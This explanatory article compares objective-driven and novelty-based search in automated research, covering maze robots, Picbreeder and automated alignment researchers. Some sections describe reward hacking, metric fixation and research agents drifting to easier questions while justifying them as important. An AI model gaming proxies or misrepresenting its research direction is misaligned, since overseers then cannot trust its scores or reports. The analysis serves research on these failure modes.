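# Fixed Objectives and Open-Ended Search in Automated Research

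## Fixed objectives, open-ended search, and two ways a score can mislead

In automated research, AI systems do some or all of the work of proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Much of this work is search. A system produces candidates, such as programs, training methods or proofs, tests them, and picks the ones to build on, usually by a numerical score. Du and Chung (2026) note in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* that the recent successes of these systems came largely in fields with a clear measure of progress or under a tightly prescribed procedure.

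This reliance on a number looks less safe in light of older work in evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions by varying them and selecting among the variants. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, found that simulated robots got through mazes more reliably when selection ignored the goal and rewarded only new behaviour. Should people then give AI research agents a number to raise, or let them follow what looks interesting? This is now a practical question in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because AI agents do some of that work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a possible future in which each generation of agents helps to align the next, and people hand over a larger share of the research every time.

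### The vocabulary of search

An objective is the quantity a search is meant to increase, such as a benchmark score or closeness to a target. The simplest way to use one is hill-climbing, which repeatedly makes a small change to the current candidate and keeps the change only if the score rises. *autoresearch*, a 2026 tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, does almost exactly this with machine-learning code. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), the tool's agent proposes a change, trains a model briefly and keeps the change only if the metric improves.

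Hill-climbing stops at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, even if better solutions exist elsewhere. A walker in fog who only steps uphill ends up on the nearest summit, which may not be the highest.

A stepping stone is an intermediate result that leads to a later discovery, whether or not it resembles that discovery. Lehman and Stanley's example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the person caught in it pulls outwards. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck. Anyone who scored each move by how far out the fingers are would therefore reject the move needed to escape.

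An archive stores earlier candidates so that the search can branch from them again. A candidate that looked useless in the tenth round is still available in the hundredth. Plain hill-climbing has no archive and keeps only its current best candidate.

Open-ended search keeps producing new results and building on them, with no fixed end point. Several researchers have tried to define it exactly. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) call a process open-ended to an observer if, after any given moment, it will eventually produce something new to that observer. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) thought this definition too loose because it includes white noise, and they set two conditions.

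Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the result of step T after seeing everything up to step t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ whose result is harder to predict, meaning that the expected value of ℓ(t, T′) is larger than that of ℓ(t, T). The system is learnable if the expected error on any given result shrinks as the observer sees more of the history before it. A television showing uniform static is learnable but stops being novel once the observer knows the distribution. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels keeps surprising the observer, but it is not learnable because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

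Both definitions need an observer, and Hughes and colleagues locate interestingness in the observer's choice of which errors to count. Freedom to follow what looks interesting therefore depends on what a particular observer finds interesting, and when a research agent works alone, that observer is the agent itself.

### A dead end one metre from the goal

For example, a robot might start in a small maze, 4 metres from a goal that lies behind a wall. A passage straight ahead ends at the wall, 1 metre short of the goal. A corridor behind the robot loops round the wall to the goal, and its mouth is 5 metres from the goal. After each run, the search measures the straight-line distance between the goal and the spot where the robot stopped. The objective is to minimise that distance.

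The table shows one series of attempts, each a small change to a candidate that the search has kept. One column is for hill-climbing on closeness. The last column is for a search that doesn't use the distance and keeps any robot that stops somewhere new, a crude version of Lehman and Stanley's novelty search.

| Where the robot stops | Distance to goal | Hill-climbing on closeness | Search for new stopping places |
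|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway up the dead end | 2.5 m | Kept (start was 4 m) | Kept |
| End of the dead end | 1 m | Kept | Kept |
| End of the dead end, by another route | 1 m | Dropped, no gain | Dropped, already in the archive |
| Mouth of the corridor | 5 m | Dropped, worse than 1 m | Kept |
| First bend of the corridor | 6 m | Never gets there | Kept |
| Second bend | 3 m | Never gets there | Kept |
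| The goal | 0 m | Never gets there | Kept, and the search ends |

Hill-climbing makes no progress after its second attempt. Once the robot is at the end of the dead end, 1 metre from the goal, a small change either leaves it there or moves it back. Hill-climbing also rejects the corridor, because a robot that stops at the corridor's mouth is 5 metres from the goal, and one that stops at the first bend is even farther away. The search would accept a route through the corridor only if a single change took the robot from the dead end to within a metre of the goal. Trying the corridor first would not have helped, because its mouth is farther from the goal than the starting point is.

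*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the general mechanism, in which scoring solutions by their distance from the goal prunes out the intermediate solutions that lead to it. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive because it misdirects the search "by actively pointing the wrong way".

A deceptive objective has the right goal but ranks the candidates along the way in the wrong order. A robot at distance zero has done what its owner wanted, but straight-line distance misranks the robots that haven't got there yet. One fix is to measure distance along the floor, through the corridor, which makes the dead end the worst place to stop. But that requires a map, and anyone with a map hardly needs the search. Lehman and Stanley make the same objection to the graded series of easier tasks that researchers build to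 steer a search around traps. Building one requires close knowledge of the domain, and perhaps nobody knows the stepping stones to an ambitious goal in advance.

Ignoring the score worked here because the maze's walls limit where a robot can stop. But Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to be unreliable where the space of possible behaviours is too vast. They also point out that it has no tendency to refine the solutions it finds, and suggest tuning the best ones with an ordinary objective-driven search.

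### When the score itself is wrong

Lehman and Stanley point out that a search that ignores the goal while exploring must still check each candidate against the goal to determine when to stop.

In the same maze, the check could instead be a radio beacon that reports arrival whenever the robot is within 1.2 metres of the goal. Radio passes through walls, so a robot in the dead end now counts as having arrived. Hill-climbing goes up the dead end and reports success. The search for new stopping places does the same on its second attempt, before it has tried the corridor. If it keeps running, its archive will eventually contain a robot that did reach the goal as well as the one in the dead end. The beacon gives both the same score, so nobody can tell which is right without a better check.

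The beacon is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A proxy is bad when its score can rise while the thing wanted does not. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations that some baseline behaviour produces. This definition explains why bad proxies tend to look good at first. Optimisation moves the system away from the baseline, and the correlation can then break down. Among robots that wander about the maze, those near the beacon are mostly near success too, but the selected robot is near the beacon without being near success.

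*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. When every policy is available, including policies that act partly at random, two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant and so does not distinguish good behaviour from bad. This theorem concerns whether policies that raise the proxy and lower the true reward exist, and a particular search may never reach those policies. For any finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

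Reward hacking usually means raising a score in a way its designers did not intend. A bad proxy can cause harm even without this. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes "metric fixation", in which an agent faithfully optimises the given metric and never questions whether it is the right one. The paper attributes this to agents treating the metric as ground truth rather than a design choice.

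### The same two failures in a research project

A researcher wants a less sycophantic chatbot, one that does not give up a correct answer merely because a user objects. An agent may try any training method it likes. The score is the percentage of 200 test conversations in which the chatbot ends on the right answer, and the untrained chatbot scores 60. (The case and its figures are fictional.)

In the first version, the test is sound. The user's objection is wrong in half of the conversations and right in the other half, so only a chatbot that weighs objections does well. Adjusting the mix of training data raises the score from 60 to 70, and further adjustments add nothing. A better method has two stages. The first trains the chatbot to state how confident it is, which on its own makes it waver and lowers the score to 55. The second trains it to yield only to objections that ought to lower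 its confidence, which raises the score to 90. An agent that hill-climbs discards the chatbot that scored 55, but an agent that stores it because nothing else behaves like it can return later and add the second stage. The test then correctly ranks the finished method first.

In the second version, the user is wrong in every test conversation, so a chatbot that never changes its answer scores 100, even though it is useless when a user is right. An agent with complete freedom may well find both this chatbot and one that weighs objections. But somebody has to rank the archive, and if they use this test, the stubborn chatbot will rank first.

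More exploration does not add the missing conversations to the test. More careful measurement does not help in the first version, because with 2,000 conversations instead of 200, the half-finished method still scores about 55, with a smaller margin of error. A held-out test, which the searching agent never sees or optimises for, catches the stubborn chatbot only if it includes users who are right. If the researcher writes the held-out conversations in the same way as the original ones, the stubborn chatbot passes again.

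A deceptive objective makes the score stall, although a stall can also mean that nothing better exists. With a bad proxy, the score may keep rising, which looks like progress until someone checks the results another way.

### Score, direction and workflow

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments by itself. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) uses the term for agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, that work in parallel and share findings and code. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes one round of such an agent's work. The agent reads a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard, ranks a few candidate ideas, writes up the best, trains a model with it, sends the model to a separate evaluator for scoring,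 and posts the result before starting again.

This is hill-climbing, but with more information than the maze robot's search had. Wen and colleagues point out that a heuristic evolutionary search judges each idea only by its score, whereas a language-model agent can read the training logs, find that a run failed for a mundane reason, and fix it. The agent can therefore get past some points where a search guided only by the score would get stuck. How far this protects it from deception is an empirical question.

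People can fix at least three things for an AAR, and discussions of "fixed goals" tend to conflate them. The first is the score, which determines what counts as improvement. The second is the starting direction. In the chatbot project, for example, one agent might start from the training data and another from the model's internal workings. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* argues that such judgements cannot be derived from the metric, and that without an outside source of direction, a metric-driven loop tends to settle into refining its current best. The third is the workflow, the order of steps an agent has to follow, such as plan, code, small trial, full run, analysis.

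A research set-up can tightly constrain the score, the direction or the way of working while leaving the others loose. In their main set-up, Wen and colleagues fixed the score, gave every agent a different and deliberately vague direction, and prescribed no workflow. Chen and colleagues also fixed the score. In some of their runs the agent had to start from a human researcher's written idea, which it could abandon after a fair try, and in others it chose its own direction. In Du and Chung's Station, an environment where several agents do research side by side, the agents have no score and choose their own directions, but a supervising agent holds each of them to its choice for a minimum period.

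The three settings also affect the two failures differently. Assigning directions, like placing some robots at the mouth of the corridor, can get a search past a deceptive objective without changing the objective, but it does nothing about the beacon. A workflow can make deception either easier or harder to overcome. If the agent must drop any idea whose first full run lowers the score, it abandons the chatbot method at 55. A rule that makes the agent stay with a direction for a while may save the method.

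Removing the score is the most drastic change, and Du and Chung describe two risks. The agent's sense of what is worth pursuing may diverge from that of human researchers, which they call judgment misalignment. The agent may also drift to easier questions and justify them as important, a form of the streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easiest to look. In both cases the agent's own taste replaces the score as the proxy, and it can be just as wrong.

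Much of alignment research has no good score to remove. Anthropic researchers distinguish crisp tasks, whose outcomes a machine can verify, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which competent experts may disagree. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that its experiment used a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it had a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. On a fuzzy task, the people in charge have to rely on either a proxy they know is poor or someone's judgement, possibly the agent's.

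## Novelty search in robot mazes and walking robots

The maze with the dead end one metre from the goal is a simplified version of an experiment in Lehman and Stanley's *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). They used simulated robots in two larger mazes to compare selection for closeness to the goal with selection for new behaviour. Their 2011 paper, *Abandoning Objectives*, reports the same maze experiments and adds a walking robot and several tests of where novelty search fails.

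### The algorithm step by step

An evolutionary algorithm needs a rule for deciding which candidates get to have offspring. Usually the rule is a fitness function, which scores each candidate by how well it meets the objective. Novelty search swaps the fitness function for a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is, and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone. One round goes like this:

1. Run the candidate and describe what it did in a list of numbers. In the maze, these are the two coordinates of the spot where the robot stopped.
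2. Compare this description with those of the current population and the archive, and find the k most similar ones, the candidate's nearest neighbours.
3. Average the distances to those k neighbours. The average is the candidate's novelty.
4. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the description to the archive.
5. Breed and mutate the candidates with the highest novelty, and start again with the offspring.

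As a formula, the novelty ρ of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest and so on, and dist is a measure of difference that the researcher picks for the task. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), later tried values from 1 to 199 in six mazes, and 15 was either the best or not significantly worse than the best with every kind of archive they tested.

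For a small calculation, let k be 3, and suppose four earlier robots stopped along a straight corridor, at the 0, 3, 6 and 9 metre marks. If the next robot stops in the same corridor at the 5 metre mark, its three nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 4 metres away, and its novelty is (1 + 2 + 4) / 3, or about 2.33. If instead it turns into a side passage at the 6 metre mark and stops 4 metres up it, its nearest neighbours are 4, 5 and 5 metres away, and its novelty is 14 / 3, or about 4.67. The search prefers the robot in the side passage, and it would do so even if the goal were at the 5 metre mark in the corridor. (The 2011 paper squares the distances. That turns the two values into 7 and 22 and keeps their order.)

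The 2008 paper started the archive threshold at 3, so in this example only the robot in the side passage would enter the archive. The algorithm lowers the threshold by 5 per cent if 2,500 evaluations pass without a new entry, and raises it by 20 per cent if more than four candidates enter in that period. A robot's novelty score also falls as more robots stop near the same spot. Once three more robots have stopped within a metre of that spot in the side passage, a robot that stops there scores 1 or less, so the search favours other locations.

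In novelty search, offspring come from the current population, so the archive is a record of where the search has been. Later systems keep the candidates themselves, along with their scores, and branch from them. Novelty search may not need a very careful record. Gomes and colleagues got better results by archiving candidates at random than by archiving the most novel ones. With k = 5, the success rate without an archive did not differ significantly from that of the best versions with one.

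### Two mazes and a control that selects at random

A small neural network controls each of Lehman and Stanley's robots. Its inputs come from six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that show roughly which way the goal lies. Its two outputs turn the robot and drive it forward. An algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolves these networks, starting with very small ones and adding nodes and connections by mutation. A robot gets 400 time steps and succeeds if it finishes within five units of the goal.

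Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with three kinds of selection and otherwise identical settings. One used fitness, a constant minus the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal, and another used novelty. The third gave every robot a random score, to check that novelty search was not just random search. The robots could sense the direction of the goal in all three versions, so novelty search removed the goal only from selection.

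Both mazes have dead ends that bring the robot close to the goal. In the medium maze, a robot can score higher than at the best dead end by getting partway along a harder, winding path. In the hard maze, the search has to go through places with much lower fitness before it finds the way to the goal. Each method had 40 runs per maze and up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| Selection by | Medium maze | Hard maze |
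|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs solved, after 56,334 evaluations on average | 3 of 40 runs solved |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs solved, after 18,274 evaluations on average | 39 of 40 runs solved, after 35,109 evaluations on average |
| Random score | 21 of 40 runs solved | 4 of 40 runs solved |

The objective helped in the medium maze, where selecting for closeness to the goal succeeded every time and selecting at random succeeded about half the time. It was still slower than selecting for novelty. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness did no better than selecting at random.

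Lehman and Stanley picked these mazes because they expected them to be deceptive. The result of 39 successes against 3 is therefore good evidence that novelty search can succeed where an objective misleads, but it doesn't show how often objectives mislead in problems that weren't chosen for being deceptive.

### A robot that walks

Novelty search might just happen to suit mazes, so Lehman and Stanley also tested it on a harder problem, a simulated two-legged robot. The robot has six movable joint axes, and its only sensors detect whether each foot is touching the ground. It has 15 seconds to travel as far as it can, and the run ends if it falls. Random controllers and their slightly mutated offspring nearly always fall over at once, so fitness provides very little guidance at the start of the search. A controller that begins to swing its legs rhythmically may fall sooner than one that lunges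 forward, so selecting for distance can discard the rhythm that walking needs.

Fitness was the squared distance from the starting point. Novelty was measured from the position of the robot's centre of mass, recorded once a second. Over 50 runs of each method, the controllers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average and those from fitness-based search travelled 2.88. The best novelty walker covered 13.7 metres and the best fitness walker 6.8. Only three of the 50 fitness runs got past four metres. About 80 per cent of the novelty runs found an oscillating gait, while more than 40 per cent of the fitness runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

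This result is less clear than the one from the hard maze. The averages are closer, and the novelty runs varied more (a standard deviation of 2.57 metres, against 1.04 for fitness). Lehman and Stanley compared only fitness and novelty, without a random control. Novelty search also used more information, because its behaviour description recorded the robot's whole path, while the fitness function used only the endpoint. They argue that fitness could not have used the timing without favouring one style of walking. That seems right, but some of the gain may still come from the richer description.

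### Why a search without a target gets anywhere

NEAT can always add another node, so the number of possible networks is effectively infinite, and a search that tried to collect them all would never finish. Lehman and Stanley argue that there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Many different networks drive the robot into the same corner, and because the behaviour description records only where the robot stops, they all count as one behaviour. After a few robots have ended up in that corner, the search gains nothing more from it. Physics limits a two-legged robot much as walls limit one in a maze, so the task supplies some of the guidance that people expect from an objective.

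The other half of the explanation is that simple behaviours run out. The first bipeds fall over, and novelty search rewards each new way of falling. Once the search has exhausted the ways to fall immediately, a robot has to stay up longer to do anything new, and eventually it has to take steps, even though walking is not the objective. In 2008 Lehman and Stanley imagined the same process for a checkers program that always loses to a world-class opponent. Novelty search would reward new ways of losing until none were left. The two did not test this, and checkers has so many ways to lose that the search might not exhaust them.

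They also thought that NEAT mattered, because a search that starts with small networks produces simple behaviours before complicated ones. Novelty search would then go from simple to complex, whereas fitness-based search goes from bad to good. The networks that novelty search found were indeed smaller, averaging about 25 connections in the medium maze against about 67 for fitness-based search. But this simple-to-complex ordering does not seem to be necessary. Gomes and colleagues also ran novelty search on a plain genetic algorithm that only adjusts the weights of a fixed-size network, and at its best setting it did about as well as NEAT at its best.

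### Who decides what counts as different

The argument that there are few behaviours depends on a person having chosen a good way to describe them. Lehman and Stanley tested this in the hard maze by changing only the description.

They first made the description of a robot's behavior longer by recording the robot's position 200 times along its route, which gives 400 numbers instead of two. Success did not drop significantly. Then they made the description coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids with 40 runs each, and only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. Runs with the worst grid, which had 16 squares, took 117,107 evaluations on average, roughly three times the usual number.

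Novelty search did much worse only when each robot was described by its fitness alone. It then solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. A robot in the dead end and a robot far along the right path can be equally distant from the goal, so they look the same under this description, and whichever comes second earns no novelty. The same would happen to the half-finished chatbot that scored 55 if the researcher filed chatbots by test score, because it would look the same as any broken chatbot that also scored 55.

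So merging behaviours sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, worked out a condition for when it does which. Their idea is that a description should merge two candidates if their descendants have the same prospects. To make this exact, let P_K(x, y) be the probability that candidate x has y as its descendant after K generations, counting mutation only. P₀(x, y) is 1 if x and y are the same candidate and 0 otherwise. After that,

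P_K(x, y) = Σ_z P_{K−1}(x, z) · Pr(z mutates into y)

The "descendant fitness probability" is the chance that x has a descendant with fitness f after K generations, calculated by adding up P_K(x, y) over every y with fitness f. Two candidates have the same prospects if these probabilities are equal for every K and every f.

Kistemaker and Whiteson tested this on an artificial problem, a 100-by-100 grid in which a point starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. They ran each version of the search 70 times, allowing two million evaluations per run. Novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average when each candidate was described by the position of its point. They then gave each candidate extra points that had no effect on success and included them in the description. With two irrelevant points, 21 of the 70 runs failed, and with three, 29 failed.

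Folding the grid along the line from start to goal merges pairs of mirror-image cells, which have identical prospects. This reduced the average number of evaluations to 27,427. Folding it along the other diagonal leaves the same number of behaviours but merges cells near the start with cells near the goal, and only 6 of 70 runs then succeeded. The size of the behaviour space therefore can't fully explain the results.

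Results on real tasks are harder to interpret. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared a description using only a robot's final position in a maze with one using eight positions along its route. The choice made no significant difference in the hard maze, and the single position was better in the medium maze. In a third maze of their own, with many narrow corridors, the single position was substantially worse, which they had not expected from their theory. They suspect that many robots got stuck in the corridors and ended up in nearly the same place by very different routes.

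Kistemaker and Whiteson's explanation for the hard maze could also explain the result of the 400-number test. Positions along a route through that maze correlate strongly with the final position, so the additional numbers add little information. Lehman and Stanley had attributed the result to NEAT starting with small networks, which Kistemaker and Whiteson say their results don't rule out.

They conclude that novelty search depends on prior knowledge closely tied to fitness, and that finding a good description may be as hard as solving the problem. In a realistic task, nobody can compute the prospects of every candidate, and anyone who could would already have the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* acknowledges this dependence fairly openly. Lehman and Stanley described each maze robot by where it stops because the task is to reach a location, so the description already uses knowledge of the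 goal. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes the general point that a person supplies the behaviour function, so what novelty search explores and the reward it ends up with depend on that person's beliefs.

This objection refutes the claim that novelty search uses no knowledge of the goal. The maze result still stands, because fitness and novelty both used only the robot's final position, yet fitness solved the hard maze 3 times and novelty solved it 39 times. Kistemaker and Whiteson also grant that describing behavior takes less knowledge than designing a well-shaped fitness function. The researcher has to know which features matter but not how they matter, so in the maze they need to know that position is important but don't need a map.

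A poor description of behaviour can make novelty search worse than random sampling. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) counted how many distinct group behaviours different methods could find in mixed swarms of simple robots. With hand-crafted features, novelty search found between 18 and 32 per cent more behaviours than the better of two random-sampling methods, depending on how the study grouped the results. With features from ResNet18, an image-recognition network not trained on swarms, random sampling found more behaviours every time.

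Researchers have tried to reduce the work of choosing behaviour descriptions by hand. Gomes and colleagues list several general-purpose descriptions, including some that researchers extract automatically from a robot's sensor readings and movements. In *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), the same three authors systematically derived features and then tried weighting them. The weights steered exploration towards more relevant regions, though the solutions were not significantly better. This approach reduces the work of choosing, but weights that favour relevant regions also bring in knowledge about the goal.

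### Open walls and large behaviour spaces

If the walls of a maze help guide novelty search toward the goal, removing some of them should make it perform worse. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that a robot could wander off into empty space. There it can keep finding new places to stop forever without learning anything about getting through the maze. Over 100 runs, novelty search solved this version five times and selection for closeness to the goal solved it twice, which is not a significant difference. Opening the maze took away novelty search's advantage, and both methods nearly always failed.

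Lehman and Stanley write that "novelty search is not a panacea" and that readers should not conclude it is better than objective-based search. They say it may not suit pattern classification, because that task lacks the natural limits that walls and physics place on a robot. They argue more broadly that an objective is only one of several kinds of information that can guide a search.

Other groups soon found the same limit. Cuccu and Gomez, in *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), noted that earlier tests had all used problems with a limited number of different solutions. On a task with a much larger solution space, selecting for novelty alone gave no advantage over selecting for fitness. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports a similar failure with robots that had to keep themselves charged. When the researchers described each swarm with four numbers, novelty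 search produced many combinations of average energy, movement and distance to the charging station, but it explored the fourth number, how many robots survived, the least. They attributed this to the larger space and the lack of correlation between the numbers. This fits Kistemaker and Whiteson's account of the hard maze, where extra numbers did no harm because they were correlated.

*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) evolved predators and prey against each other and measured where each search method spent its effort. It divided the behaviour space into 625 regions and looked separately at those that contained good solutions. Fitness-based search explored the least and tended to settle on a single class of solutions. Novelty search in both populations explored the most overall, but not in the regions with good solutions, and its fitness scores suffered. The paper's explanation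 is that novelty search spent too much effort on behaviours that were new but bad.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* similarly concludes that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and proposes using human judgement to direct it. Researchers in evolutionary robotics have more often addressed this problem by bringing back the objective.

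### Mixing novelty with the goal

*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) treats pure novelty search and optimisation with added novelty as two separate problems. In pure novelty search, the aim is a collection of solutions that differ from one another. In the mixed problem there is an objective to raise, and novelty is there to help. Its formula for the mixture is a weighted sum, which in its simplest form is

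score(x) = w · novelty(x) + (1 − w) · fitness(x)

with both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Cuccu and Gomez had proposed a blend of this kind in 2011.

In the small maze, a search that blends fitness and novelty can still escape the dead end if novelty has enough weight. Suppose that w, the weight on novelty, is one half and that most of the population has crowded into the dead end, one metre from the goal. A robot there has a fitness of 1, but because it has so many neighbours its novelty is close to 0, so it scores about one half. The first robot to stop at the mouth of the corridor has a novelty of 1 if it is the most isolated, so it scores at least one half however bad its fitness is, and it survives. If w is one quarter, the crowded robots score about 0.75, and the newcomer may score as little as 0.25 and disappear, leaving the population in the dead end.

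Gomes and colleagues ran the most complete comparison. They tested fitness alone, novelty alone and several mixtures of the two in six mazes, with 30 runs per method in each maze. About 60 per cent of the space was irrelevant to the goal in one non-deceptive maze, compared with 99.5 per cent in an open maze.

Two mixtures of novelty and fitness solved the mazes significantly more often than all the other methods, including fitness alone and novelty alone. One was the weighted sum with equal weights. The other scored novelty and fitness separately and favoured candidates that no rival beat on both. Their success rates did not differ significantly, but the version with separate scores explored the space more evenly, and only slightly less evenly than novelty search alone. Raising the weight on novelty to 75 per cent in the weighted sum gave little benefit over pure novelty.

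This is the best evidence in this literature for mixtures, and it changes what the 2011 maze result seems to imply. Distance to the goal was nearly useless as the only guide in the hard maze, but in a set of mazes that included several deceptive ones, it improved the search when given half the weight. The objective contained useful information, and the harm came from selecting on it alone. All of this evidence comes from mazes, though, and Gomes and colleagues warn that the best weight could depend on the task. Lehman and Stanley also cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone reached solutions fastest and the combination found more exact ones, so the better method may depend on whether the researcher wants any solution soon or a precise one.

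The objective can also serve as an entry requirement, so that a candidate earns its novelty score only if it meets some minimum standard. Lehman and Stanley proposed this themselves in 2010, after their trouble with the open maze. A later variant sets the minimum at the current population's median fitness and gives zero to every candidate below it. In the predator and prey study, this variant explored the good regions about as thoroughly as any method tried. It beat pure novelty search in the less deceptive of the six mazes and did worse in the highly deceptive ones. Gomes and colleagues attributed its low overall success to deception. In the small maze, for example, when more than half of the robots are in the dead end, the minimum is one metre from the goal. A robot at the mouth of the corridor is farther away than that, so it gets zero however new its behaviour is.

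## Picbreeder: images found without a target and not recovered with one

Novelty search has no goal, but a person still has to write the formula that measures difference. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, had neither a goal nor a formula. Visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked, and they found skulls, butterflies, cars and apples, although nearly all the images the system can draw are meaningless blobs. In 2011 Stanley, one of the people behind Picbreeder, and Brian Woolley set six of these images as targets for the same evolutionary algorithm. It failed in every run on three of the six.

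### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder draws each image with a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). For each pixel, the network takes the position (x, y and the distance d from the centre) and returns a shade or colour. Its nodes compute simple functions such as sines and bell curves, which makes regular patterns easy to draw. For example, a bell curve has the same value at x and −x, so a network that uses x only through a bell curve draws an image whose left half mirrors its right.

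A visitor to Picbreeder saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The software mutated the networks that generated them, crossed the networks if the visitor had chosen several parents, and showed 15 offspring. It used a version of NEAT, the algorithm that also evolved Lehman and Stanley's maze robots. Visitors could publish images they liked, and anyone else could then branch from them. The public gallery was therefore the search's archive. By Stanley's count in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the site had almost 10,000 evolved images and over 1,000 users after seven years.

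Picbreeder as a whole had no goal, though some of its visitors did. Woolley and Stanley (2011) report in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that newcomers with no image in mind frequently found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations, often by branching from an image that looked nothing like the result. People who came to breed one specific thing often found the site frustrating.

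Their main example is an image called the Skull. Its line of descent is 74 generations long, and the earlier images in it look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley write that users picked these because they liked them, and that nobody was searching for a skull. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same line in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They found that left-right symmetry, which the Skull's network inherited, appeared somewhere between generations 20 and 36, and that a face-like image with eyes and a mouth came before anything that resembled a skull.

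### Six old images become targets

When an algorithm fails on a benchmark, people usually conclude that it is too weak or cannot represent a solution. Neither explanation works for the failures in Woolley and Stanley's experiment, because the same software with the same kind of network had already produced every target.

They replaced the human with a score for resemblance. For each image they computed a list of features, namely the grey value of every pixel on a 128-by-128 grid and the change in grey between adjacent pixels. If c is a feature of the candidate and t is the same feature of the target, the fitness comes from three steps:

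d(c, t) = 1 − e^(−5·|c − t|)

err = the average of d over all the features

fitness = 1 − err²

A feature off by 0.1 has a d of about 0.39, and one off by 0.5 has a d of about 0.92. A perfect copy has a fitness of 1. Woolley and Stanley counted a run as successful if its fitness passed 0.75, a threshold they checked by looking at images that scored above it.

Each target had 20 runs, with a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15 and a limit of 30,000 generations. A run that reached the limit tried 4.5 million images. The Skull's lineage on Picbreeder took 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images in total.

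To check the fitness function, they first gave the search the correct wiring for the easiest target and let it evolve only the five connection weights. It reached the threshold in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations. In the main experiment the search had to find the wiring as well. The table gives the averages for the runs that succeeded, with the figures for the original Picbreeder image in brackets.

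| Target | Successful runs, out of 20 | Generations | Functions in the network | Connections in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 (1) | 19.5 (6) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 (12) | 20.3 (7) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 (12) | 18 (10) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 | none (5) | none (9) | none (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 | none (90) | none (25) | none (75) |
| Skull | 0 | none (74) | none (23) | none (57) |

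Simple is a randomly generated picture from the first generation, yet the targeted search failed six times to reproduce it. When the search succeeded on Simple and Crescent, the networks it produced had roughly three to five times as many parts as the originals.

Woolley and Stanley conclude that targeted search fails on harder images and succeeds on easier ones, but with drawbacks. Warp fits this conclusion less well than the other images. Picbreeder produced it in five generations with a smaller network than the Eye's, but no targeted run came close. So how hard an image is for targeted search doesn't depend simply on how complicated its network is or how long people took to find it.

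### How a target could spoil the network as well as the route

The searches failed because the images that served as stepping stones to the Eye look nothing like an eye for the first seven generations or so, and a search that rewards resemblance discards them. Woolley and Stanley add that a better, stricter measure of resemblance would penalise those early images even more. The one run that did find the Eye went through images that resembled it all along, and took 4,840 generations.

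Their explanation for the oversized networks is newer. Fitness rises whenever part of the image gets closer to the target, so the search adds a bit of network to fix one patch, then another bit to fix the next. For a face, it may add one structure that darkens the left eye and later a different one that darkens the right. A breeder on Picbreeder may choose a symmetric blob early on because symmetry is attractive. Every later change then affects both sides, and the network needs only one description of an eye. Someone could later enlarge both eyes by changing one number in that network, but would have to find and change several unrelated numbers in the network evolved toward a target.

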